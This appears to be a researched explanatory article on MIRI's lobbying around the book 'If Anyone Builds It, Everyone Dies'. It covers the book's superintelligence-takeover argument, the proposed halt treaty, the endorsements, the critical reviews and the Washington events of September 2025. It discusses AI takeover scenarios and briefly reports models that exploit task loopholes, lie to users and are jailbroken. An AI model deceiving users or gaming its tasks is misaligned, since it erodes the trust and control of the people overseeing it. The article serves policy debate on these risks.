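# Capitol Hill briefings and outreach around the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

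## The book, its authors and what they asked of government

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that Little, Brown and Company published in the United States on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any company or country builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. By superintelligence they mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially every mental task. They want governments to prevent this outcome by international agreement. Around the launch, they and their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made their case to US lawmakers at public events, in broadcasts and in private meetings. Little is recorded about the private meetings outside MIRI's own accounts. No known public record identifies a Capitol Hill briefing on the book in September 2025 or lists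 the offices that attended one.

MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption within a few years. From about 2003 MIRI worked on what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Soares joined in 2014, ran the institute from 2015 and became its president in 2023, when Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive.

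In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI said it had changed course because alignment work had gone too slowly, there and everywhere else, and because it thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research (work on the most capable general-purpose systems). The communications strategy that MIRI (2024) had published in May of that year gave the aim as "to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". MIRI also wrote there that policymakers "deal mostly in compromise", which is a difficulty for MIRI because its main demand is hard to meet partway.

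Most of this effort in 2025 centered on the book. In a newsletter before the launch, MIRI called it its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". The money behind it was modest by Washington standards. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's 2025 appeal, its first since 2019, raised $3,409,437 with matching funds, against a goal of $6 million. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, which limits how much it may lobby.

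### The extinction argument

The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. They set up a network of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and an automated training process adjusts them until the outputs score well. Engineers do not write the AI's behaviour out in code, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as grown, not designed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's governance team, states that, as a result, nobody can say with any certainty why a trained network made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training, whereas a programmer can find the faulty line when ordinary software misbehaves.

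The authors next consider what such a system would want, using "want" to mean only that it steers persistently towards some outcome. They argue that training tends to produce systems that pursue goals, because those systems do better on many of the tasks that training rewards. But a great many different goals could produce the same performance during training, and no one can write a preferred goal directly into the weights. The authors conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with aims that differ from human ones. Scher and colleagues argue that developers lack control even now, citing models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and how easily outsiders can craft inputs that get past a model's restrictions.

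The last part of the argument is the conflict between humanity and superintelligence. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict which moves will beat them but can be sure of losing. The authors expect the same for humanity against a system that is better at everything. Such a system could cause human extinction without hating anyone, either on purpose or as a side effect, because people use resources it could put to its own purposes and might build a rival to it. This conclusion applies only to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, so it does not rule out that a safe version could someday exist.

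Critics most dispute the claim that training will fail to give AI the goals its developers intend, and they object above all to the authors' near-certainty about it. Scher and colleagues grant that experts differ on how hard alignment is, and the estimates they collect are well below the certainty expressed in the book's title. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who takes the danger seriously, has given a figure of 20%. The journalist Sigal Samuel objected that the authors "are no longer thinking in terms of probabilities", as quoted in *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer from the week of the book's launch.

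A narrower dispute is about whether everyone would die. One commenter on the LessWrong post *New report* argued that a superintelligence would give up only a tiny share of the resources within its reach by leaving humans the Earth, so it would have to care about people only a little to spare them. The commenter knew of nobody whose strategy depended on this question, except when deciding which arguments to publicise.

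A legislator has to accept less of this argument than the book's title suggests. Scher and colleagues base their policy case on a 10% chance of extinction, which they call unacceptable by the standards of any other industry. But a 10% risk justifies a halt lasting decades only if less drastic remedies would fail, and that depends partly on how hard alignment is. AI companies hope, for instance, to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work, given far more caution than the field now shows. They still call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

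### The halt agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the May 2025 research paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The governance team found unacceptable risk in all but one, in which countries build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it for a long time. The book's website carries a draft of such an agreement, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which a paper by Scher and colleagues revised in November 2025. Both versions propose essentially the same halt agreement.

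It would cap the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. Anyone could train a system with fewer than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run beforehand and submit to monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit for a new model. People could keep using existing models.

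Inspectors cannot easily observe software, so the draft agreement regulates hardware. It would cover any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The book had named half that number as clearly safe. Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of every chip. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras at the facilities, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to check that the operator had described them honestly. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. New chips would be monitored from the factory, which is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow.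 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the November text notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML builds.

But limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would in four years achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today (3⁴ is 81). The agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and, in the draft treaty, approaches to AI beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

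Enforcement begins with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, both versions permit cyber operations and military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, including those of countries that never signed.

The versions differ most over who is in charge. The draft treaty sets up a new International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, which can make most decisions by majority vote. In the November text, the council at first consists of only the United States and China and acts by consensus, and each country relies heavily on its own intelligence services to check the other. The consensus rule gives the United States a veto, which probably makes the idea easier to raise in Washington. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead in AI among its drawbacks, and they say the political will does not exist. MIRI has compiled official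 Chinese statements of willingness to engage on AI governance going back to at least 2017, but that is far from a willingness to halt.

If the president submitted the agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent. Article IX requires each country to create or empower a domestic agency to police restricted research, and to pass or amend the laws needed to punish offenders. In the United States, that means ordinary legislation passed by both chambers of Congress. Scher and colleagues also list steps the government could begin at once, including tracking where AI chips are, developing hardware that reports a chip's location and use, opening hotlines with Beijing, and arranging for AI companies to share important developments with officials in confidence. Congress could order or fund most of these without a treaty.

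The book's site gave less support to small steps, and it offered a draft treaty rather than a bill that Congress could introduce. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI reports that unnamed members of the House and Senate had asked which concrete legislative proposals would help. It replied that it was not expert in policy and had much more to say about measures that would address the core problem than about easier bills that might serve as stepping stones. In a note to the treaty, it advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. By November its governance team had written a staged path that begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration, though the team labelled the path hypothetical.

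### How outsiders reach Congress

The most basic form of contact is a staff meeting, in which two or three people from an organisation talk to the aide who handles technology for a member of Congress. Sometimes the member attends too. Nobody has to publish a record of the meeting. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies, does not apply to Congress, so the office can keep its calendars, emails and notes private. Registered lobbyists must file quarterly reports, but these list the chamber and subject, not the office they visited.

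A briefing gathers members of Congress or aides from several offices to hear outsiders on a subject. It may produce an invitation, a sign-in sheet or a photograph that might surface later, but it has no official transcript. For a hearing, a committee announces the event, names the witnesses, takes written testimony and usually keeps a recording and a transcript. *Turner Lee Oversight Testimony* (Turner Lee, 2025), for example, is a footnoted statement on AI from September 2025 that anyone can still read and check. Public events such as book talks often leave a recording or press coverage, which shows who spoke but seldom who in the audience worked for Congress.

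In 2023 Bourgon took part in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, where senators and their staff listened to invited outsiders. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking each guest for their probability of doom. According to a correction in The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, Bourgon provided a written statement and answered lawmakers' questions. Readers can learn from such a statement what the visitor said, but little about what the senators thought of it.

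Congressional offices and their visitors both have reasons to keep meetings private. An office may want to hear an alarming argument without appearing to endorse it, and a visitor who publicises the conversation may not get another. MIRI said that some of its 2024 communications work "requires discretion or timing" and that it was holding back discussion of that part. This silence makes MIRI's claims about such meetings hard to confirm or refute.

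### Washington in the launch week

That September, the main AI question for Republicans in Congress was federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* reduces the question to which state laws should go and what federal framework should replace them. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Transformer reported that Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, now said the idea was "not at all dead". A House Judiciary panel took up preemption two days after the book came out, and the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, told Punchbowl News that "you don't want California running the show." Brett Guthrie, chairman of House Energy and Commerce, took a similar view. Darrell Issa, also a Republican, warned that preempting the states "without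 a solution" would be badly received.

White House officials talked about AI as a race. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI, defined victory that week: "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was reportedly trying to get Senate Republicans to drop or weaken the GAIN Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. The administration wanted to sell more chips abroad, so it was unlikely to sponsor an agreement to count and lock up the world's supply.

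Other concerns about AI did get attention in Washington. On the day of publication, bereaved parents told Congress that chatbots had encouraged their children's self-harm and suicide. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was in Washington that week to argue for tighter chip exports, and repeated his estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Nancy Mace, a Republican, asked a witness at a House cybersecurity subcommittee when to expect the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control. Transformer reported in the same issue that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that had lobbied for binding AI safety law, had shut down.

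## How Washington's policy world received the book

In its 2024 strategy, more than a year before the book was published, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience but warned that some of them lacked the background to check its claims. It therefore also wanted to reach the people they go to for advice, especially those with experience in national security. It was less hopeful about convincing the people officials recognise as AI experts. By the spring of 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had a manuscript to show, and MIRI began asking former security officials, among others, to endorse it.

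### Who would sign

Bourgon passed copies to many of these readers himself and announced their endorsements on 18 June, in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He did not say how many people MIRI had asked. Soon afterwards, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) wrote of national security professionals, "I think we only approached seven." By his account, five praised the book strongly and one, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified statement. The seventh cited a lack of time, which Soares thought might be a polite refusal.

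These figures come from Soares's memory. He says the team tried to keep a table of its approaches, but it soon became chaotic. The figures also don't quite match the published names. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists four endorsers besides Shanahan in its national security section: Suzanne Spaulding, Jon Wolfsthal, R.P. Eddy and Brooke Taylor, who runs a company called Defending Our Country. Soares did not name his five. The missing one may be Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, whose praise appears under another heading.

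MIRI did worse with other groups. It emailed famous strangers, including Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment. It did better where it could find even a slight personal connection, which seems to be how it reached Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist who chaired the Federal Reserve under George W. Bush and Obama.

Serving officials were mostly unwilling to endorse the book publicly. Bourgon had talked to members of Congress, people in the executive branch and staff of both, and he reported that many declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Soares wrote that none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would endorse it yet. The officials on the published list of endorsers are all identified by former government posts.

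### What the endorsers agreed to

Bernanke recommended the book as a "clearly written and compelling account" of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose", but did not mention a treaty. Spaulding had worked for both parties in Congress and later ran the part of the Department of Homeland Security that is now the government's main cybersecurity agency. She wrote that the issue "merits — really demands — our attention", and that readers need not agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions. Schneier thought that both sceptics and believers needed to understand the arguments.

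Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which coordinated the use of AI across the armed forces. Bourgon wrote that people he knew in Washington were surprised that Shanahan commented at all. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but said this might be a failure of his imagination. He still thought the book's proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserved serious consideration.

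Wolfsthal, formerly the Obama administration's senior nuclear security adviser, went furthest. He wrote that the book makes a compelling case that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would almost certainly annihilate humanity, and he called on governments to act together. Eddy, a former National Security Council director, told readers to "demand the guardrails". But neither spelled out what governments should do, and no endorser on the national security list mentioned a cap on training runs, a register of chips or strikes on data centres.

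An aide who read these statements in full could fairly conclude that several experienced security officials thought the warning deserved a hearing, but not that they supported the halt agreement or even that they all believed the extinction argument. This distinction is easier to miss in the shorter quotations used to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishers routinely trim praise, but the trimmed version of Spaulding's statement omits her remark that readers need not agree.

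Printed praise is also a selected sample, because book jackets carry only favourable opinions. This is less of a concern if Soares remembers correctly that six of the seven security professionals gave MIRI something it could use. He also says that some endorsers started out quite sceptical and that many had no earlier relationship with MIRI. Still, seven is a small number, and MIRI chose whom to ask.

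Soares concluded from the endorsements that people in Washington respond well to advocates who state the danger bluntly. He had been arguing about this with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have survived, while Soares thought it was already too mild for anyone to connect it with extinction. Citing Senator Ted Cruz's warning that regulation would put the United States behind China, he argued that politicians saw AI as an ordinary industry threatened by red tape. He wrote that if people really expected everyone to die, a bill asking for annual reports would look "fishy".

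The friend, whom Soares consulted about which names would impress Washington, admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what people there could discuss. The friend also cautioned that success in 2025 would not show that the same approach would have worked in 2023. The endorsements are also limited evidence that the approach worked, because most of the security endorsers had already left government and had no voters or party leaders to answer to. The people in office, whose votes MIRI needed, heard the same blunt message and kept their praise private.

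### The reviews

Several of the most critical reviews came from writers who already took the danger seriously. Shakeel Hashim wanted a book that would prompt policy action and thought the writing had spoiled the chance. In Transformer's *Book Review*, he called the book "unbearably smug" and criticised its self-referential parables, tangled sentences and five misplaced pages on Chernobyl. He thought the style "does not project competence", a serious fault when the authors propose "draconian" remedies backed by the threat of bombing data centres.

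Hashim accepted that such measures could make sense if, as the authors believe, superintelligence may arrive without warning. But he thought they had spent too little time explaining why policymakers should choose these measures and why other proposals would fail. He also thought they had described the measures in "the most shocking way possible", when they could have pointed out that the threat of force implicitly backs all international agreements.

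Hashim also objected to the argument. The book says a superintelligence would have goals very different from ours, but he did not think it showed why such a system would therefore exterminate us, since humans keep monkeys around. MIRI is not known to have published a reply to Hashim, but a reader defended the book beneath his review. The reader noted that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, and that the book's online resources answer the same question using horses. The reader added that a 233-page book could not cover everything and that the website covers much of what it leaves out. This is a reasonable defence of the book's reasoning, but it doesn't help much with a busy official who has only the book.

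In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp jump from AI that is worse than humans at most intellectual tasks to AI that is far better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and that engineers almost never solve a hard problem without learning from failures. Collier replied that this dooms the attempt only if earlier AI systems are too different from the superintelligence for developers to learn anything from them. If progress is continuous, she argued, developers can make their mistakes on weaker systems and learn from them. She wrote that the book barely mentions fast takeoff and never defends it.

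She did not think readers could ignore this dispute and simply welcome the book for raising the alarm. In her view, the book's plan to monitor chips follows from specific beliefs, for instance that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can watch or counter. People who reject those beliefs have reason to support different research and laws. She wrote that more mainstream safety organisations think the plan is impossible to carry out and would "tank the global economy" if anyone managed it.

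Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He said Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their takeover story so that the AI can't improve itself much until humans have already lost control, to show that their argument does not need a fast takeoff. He argued that there is only one try because failure would be irreversible. He compared this to having a single chance to deflect an asteroid. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but if they miss, everyone still dies. Harms welcomed slow progress because it would give researchers more practice on weaker systems, but he said it would not give them a second attempt at a system able to take over the world.

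On the economy, Harms pointed out that the book proposes monitoring only people with more than eight top-end chips, which cost over $200,000, and that few people keep such equipment at home. He conceded that Nvidia's share price would fall and that other technology companies' share prices probably would too, but he disputed that giving up future gains from AI amounts to wrecking the existing economy.

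Replying in the comments, Collier agreed that she had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, but she maintained that the story needs some large break between the dangerous AI and its predecessors. She also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. The AI in the book relies heavily on biological engineering, for example, and biologists had told her that it would take many slow experiments, however clever the experimenter.

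Collier added that she would have agreed with a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die, but she rejected the claim that every current plan must fail. This is probably the most important disagreement for legislators, who can weigh a halt against safety research, monitoring or stricter rules for developers only if they accept Collier's version.

Kelsey Piper made a similar point with different reasoning. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* she accepted that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals could kill us, and compared humans planning to contain it with five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. But she thought the book relied on two further premises that it hardly argued for. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. She wrote that many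 people expect something more like a much better ChatGPT. She guessed that the companies' current projects would produce AI that is superhuman in some respects but far from superintelligent in general.

The other premise is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Piper thought researchers had learned a lot from watching present systems try to deceive people, and she did not think the authors had proved that the world can't afford to learn more. Waiting would be too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she found that claim the weakest part of their case. She had also been unsure before reading the book whether training could give AI safe goals, and she remained unsure afterwards. Training does make some behaviour reliable, since a chatbot always answers "four" when asked for two plus two, but the authors think alignment is far harder.

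MIRI is not known to have replied to Piper, but her review includes Yudkowsky's general answer to people who prefer to wait. He argues that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it first and investigate afterwards. He also thinks his more moderate colleagues make themselves less persuasive when they warn that AI may end all life and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. Soares had told his friend something similar about SB 1047. Piper did not know who was right about public opinion. She granted that the book's online notes usually supplied the missing arguments, but she expected even fewer people to check the notes than to finish the book.

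Although she found gaps in the argument, her policy conclusion was close to MIRI's. She wanted the government to ban companies from building superintelligence and to work with other countries to stop it everywhere. She doubted, however, that the world would agree to stop without proof that superintelligence was near and uncontrollable. She also accused chief executives of promising superintelligence to investors while assuring Congress that regulation would be premature.

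In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), Sigal Samuel focused on how certain Yudkowsky and Soares were. She reported that Yudkowsky had put the odds of extinction at 99.5% and that Soares told her his figure was "above 95 percent". She found much of the book "alarmingly compelling" while reading it, then found the opposing view, that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt, compelling too. She took this as a sign that she was comparing two worldviews, each a bundle of assumptions, evidence and values. She warned that a worldview can seem convincing as a whole even when one of its assumptions is wrong.

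Soares objected to her use of the word "risk". He told her that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk"; they shout at the driver to stop. The comparison works only for someone who already believes disaster is ahead, which is the point in dispute. But Harms wrote that he and some of his colleagues at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and the MIRI governance team's policy case starts from a risk of only 10%.

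Later reviews repeatedly raised the lack of proof. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the book for Lawfare, a national security law site that publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, was much more hostile. Its reviewer said that the authors had supported an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of the extraordinary evidence it needed.

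### "Doomer" as a political label

Many of the industry's allies in Washington called the people who made this argument "doomers" rather than engaging with it in this detail. The word usually means someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, and Samuel used it simply to describe Yudkowsky. In fights over legislation, opponents extended it to people with much more ordinary aims.

While Congress was considering the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, Nvidia blamed the measure on AI doomers. Its Senate sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, defended it as an "America First" policy against China. The proposal was far short of the halt the book calls for, and there is no evidence that Nvidia had the book in mind. But Nvidia's campaign gave Republican offices a reason to be wary of anything that sounded like the extinction argument, including chip controls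 they might support on other grounds.

By 2026, political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were calling the AI safety community "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). They accused it of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, in which some of the movement's largest donors had invested early. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post and started his own political committee, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

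The accusation about Anthropic does not apply well to MIRI, since the halt agreement would stop Anthropic's frontier work along with everyone else's. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI fairness and accountability, told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarised the field. Policymakers now felt they had to either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, and she thought this was undermining their response to AI's effects on civil rights.

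The "doomer" label was most closely connected to the book after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Industry figures, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer found posts about Yudkowsky and Soares's book on a Substack account that bore the suspect's name. Whoever wrote the posts evidently knew of the book, but the posts do not establish a motive for the attack.

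## Events in Washington in September 2025

Soares spoke about the book at a Washington bookshop ten days after publication. The following Monday he was due to speak at an event run by the news company Semafor, with Senator Mark Kelly on the same programme. Neither event was a briefing for congressional offices, and no other event in the city that month is known to have advertised either author as a speaker.

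### The bookshop talk

Soares discussed the book with Jon Wolfsthal, one of its endorsers, at the Politics and Prose bookshop at The Wharf, on the city's south-west waterfront. According to the shop's announcement, *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the talk began at 7 p.m. on Friday 26 September. Admission was free, and seating was first come, first served. MIRI (2025) also advertised audience questions and a book signing on Bluesky.

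Wolfsthal is director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group. Before joining Obama's National Security Council, he advised Joe Biden, then vice president, on nuclear security and nonproliferation. He was well qualified to ask whether an arms control agreement for AI chips could work, but it is unknown whether he did. There is no known recording of the conversation, and no one in the audience has published an account. A week later MIRI called the conversation a "great event" and thanked Wolfsthal and everyone who came.

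There is also no evidence that congressional staff attended. Seating was first come, first served, so there was probably no guest list. Many members of Congress have left for home by Friday evening, but plenty of their aides live in the city and could have walked in.

### How Soares argued for a halt that week

The day before the talk, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, published a podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). The host, Jon Bateman, who co-directs Carnegie's programme on technology and international affairs, said that many of his listeners worked in foreign policy and might have negotiated over nuclear arms. The interview is therefore the best available guide to how Soares presented his case to Washington's specialists that week.

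Bateman observed that much of the AI safety field agrees that superintelligence could wipe people out, but that only a minority wants to stop AI research. Soares thought this overstated the disagreement. Many of those researchers doubt that a stop is possible, he said, which is different from thinking it a bad idea. Some of them put the chance of disaster at 25%, and a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing. Unlike a city closing its own bridge, a government that stops AI work at home still has to worry about what other countries are doing, and Bateman pressed Soares on that.

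He asked why poorer countries would accept a freeze that left the United States ahead, China slightly behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares answered that only the race to superintelligence would have to stop, so other countries could still catch up on self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots, and that the United States could let them use American chips remotely. That would soften the objection but leave those countries dependent on American hardware.

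Bateman, who had taken part in discussions about international limits on cyber operations, said that such efforts very often stall over monitoring and enforcement. He asked what would happen if the country that broke the agreement had nuclear weapons. Soares hoped that countries would first recognise that building superintelligence was against their own interests. Treaty monitoring would come next, and then non-violent sabotage, for which he gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. He accepted military force as a last resort, and wanted governments to state in advance that they feared superintelligence at least as much as nuclear war, so that nobody would misjudge how they might react.

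Bateman replied that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran, and that Israel and the United States had later attacked the country militarily. Soares said that "you start with the delaying actions". Neither really explained how a strike on a nuclear-armed state would stay limited. Bateman suggested that it might stay limited if the attackers had persuaded that state that they only wanted to stop superintelligence, and Soares agreed.

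Soares cited the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as proof that countries can act together against a shared danger. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others, while the halt agreement would forbid what several leading AI companies say they are trying to build.

He said there wasn't much appetite in Washington for a halt, mostly because people in policy knew AI only from chatbots that solve hard mathematics problems and then fail at simple questions. He said he had talked with some elected officials who understood the danger, and that "some people are pretty spooked", but that many felt unable to say so in public. He did not give names or dates.

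### The Semafor evening

The second event had a more obvious connection to Congress. Semafor's *How do we ensure AI remains humanity's greatest tool* announced a programme and reception in Washington from 6 to 8 p.m. on Monday 29 September, with Soares and Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, as the speakers. In language close to MIRI's own, the invitation described companies racing towards superintelligence and raised the question of what guardrails would protect humanity. One of the moderators was Burgess Everett, who runs Semafor's coverage of Congress.

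Kelly talked to Everett about jobs. The next morning, *AI could spur millions of layoffs, Kelly warns* (Chalfant, 2025) reported Kelly's prediction that AI could put millions of Americans out of work by the end of the decade unless the government set guardrails and retrained workers. Kelly had recently published a plan for technology companies to pay into a fund to deal with those losses. Chalfant, also one of the evening's moderators, wrote only about Kelly.

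Soares probably spoke too, since Semafor had advertised him, but no known report confirms it. It is also unclear whether he and Kelly were ever on stage together. They could have met at the reception, and Kelly could have heard the extinction argument there or while in the audience, but there is no evidence of either. Semafor required guests to register beforehand and show photo identification, so it must have known who was coming, but no guest list is public.

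Chalfant's article is a few paragraphs about a senator's most newsworthy remark, so extinction may have come up that evening without being reported. Still, the article's choice of subject fits a complaint Soares made about six months later. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted him as saying that people in Washington "still think that the issue is about job loss and the economy". Kelly's remarks suggest one reason. Layoffs would hurt identifiable voters, and a senator can propose a fund to help them without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

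### Capitol Hill and Anthropic's visit

No known source reports a briefing, reception or staff event about the book on Capitol Hill that September. A large event sponsored by a member of Congress would probably have left an invitation or a photograph. MIRI was also eager for publicity, and during those two weeks it posted about the bookshop talk, the book's place on the bestseller lists and the authors' television appearances. It is therefore fairly unlikely that MIRI held a large, open briefing.

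The same reasoning does not work for private staff meetings, which seldom leave a public record. MIRI's posts are an incomplete guide even to public events. None of its known posts from those weeks mentions the Semafor evening, which Semafor had advertised on its website and which had a senator on the programme. The lack of a MIRI post about a private meeting is therefore very weak evidence that no meeting took place.

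Anthropic's outreach that month is much better documented. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, told Axios about the company's plans in advance. Gold and Curi (2025) reported in *AI+ Government* on 12 September that Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would spend the following week visiting members of the House and Senate, including party leaders and committee heads. Anthropic also planned to double its Washington staff and open an official office there in 2026, because it had outgrown its coworking space.

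Clark said he wanted lawmakers to expect AI products on a far larger scale within a year, affecting many more parts of their constituents' lives. He also wanted Congress to pass a law requiring AI companies to publish how they test for safety and assess risks. Until Congress acted, Anthropic was supporting SB 53, a California bill with similar requirements.

The visit began on Monday 15 September, the day before the book came out, when Anthropic held a public event called the Futures Forum at Union Station, near the Capitol. TIME reported that more than 500 people came, including State Department staff, think tank researchers and people who work on AI safety. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran a vending machine in the lobby, setting the prices and handling customers' requests. The machine was losing money, partly because Claude gave too many discounts.

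In their speeches, Clark predicted that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027, and Amodei attacked officials who saw AI as a race to sell American technology abroad. Amodei thought they were missing a national security issue. He also said that AI might displace more workers than earlier technologies had, and that the government would need some policy to soften the effects, though he didn't yet know what. A White House economist disagreed at a later panel, saying that AI had not yet made workers productive enough to threaten jobs on that scale.

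Anthropic's leaders were talking to Washington about some of the same dangers as Soares, and Amodei's 25% estimate matched the figure in Soares's bridge comparison. But Amodei wanted disclosure rules and chip controls, which would let Anthropic keep building, whereas Soares thought a risk that large was reason enough to stop.

On 19 September, the newsletter Transformer covered Anthropic's visit to lawmakers under the heading "Influence". It mentioned the book in a list of its own articles and in a section on what people were saying about AI. The "Influence" section also covered suggestions to Congress on biological risks by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, so money alone doesn't explain the placement. The editors evidently saw the book that week as a contribution to public debate, although its authors had written it partly for policymakers.

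But one newsletter's headings are weak evidence about who was meeting whom, and that issue came out a week before the bookshop talk and ten days before the Semafor evening. Axios, TIME and Transformer covered Anthropic's week of visits to the offices of congressional leaders, but their accounts don't name any member of Congress whom Clark or Amodei met. The only congressional employee mentioned is an unnamed Senate aide, who told TIME how many AI lobbyists they now get introduced to. We know about the meetings largely because Anthropic announced them. Since the press named no offices even for a company worth billions, the lack of named offices in MIRI's case is not surprising and can't show that MIRI had no meetings.

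With its announcement, Anthropic let every office in Congress know that other offices were hearing from the company and what it wanted from them. MIRI said so little that an aide who was curious about the halt agreement in September 2025 had no such signal that other offices were considering it too. This mattered because, by Soares's account, several officials already took the idea seriously but felt unable to discuss it in public.

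### Copies for congressional offices

Some members of Congress had evidently seen the book before it came out, since Bourgon and Soares both reported private praise from them. There is no known record of MIRI or the publisher sending a copy to every office.

Sending books to Congress is common. In an online discussion about promoting "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", one person pointed out that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had recently sent Congress 535 copies of its own new book, one for each voting member. This person suggested that MIRI consider handing out copies in Washington, because people there, including congressional aides, seemed to spend much less time online than people in technology.

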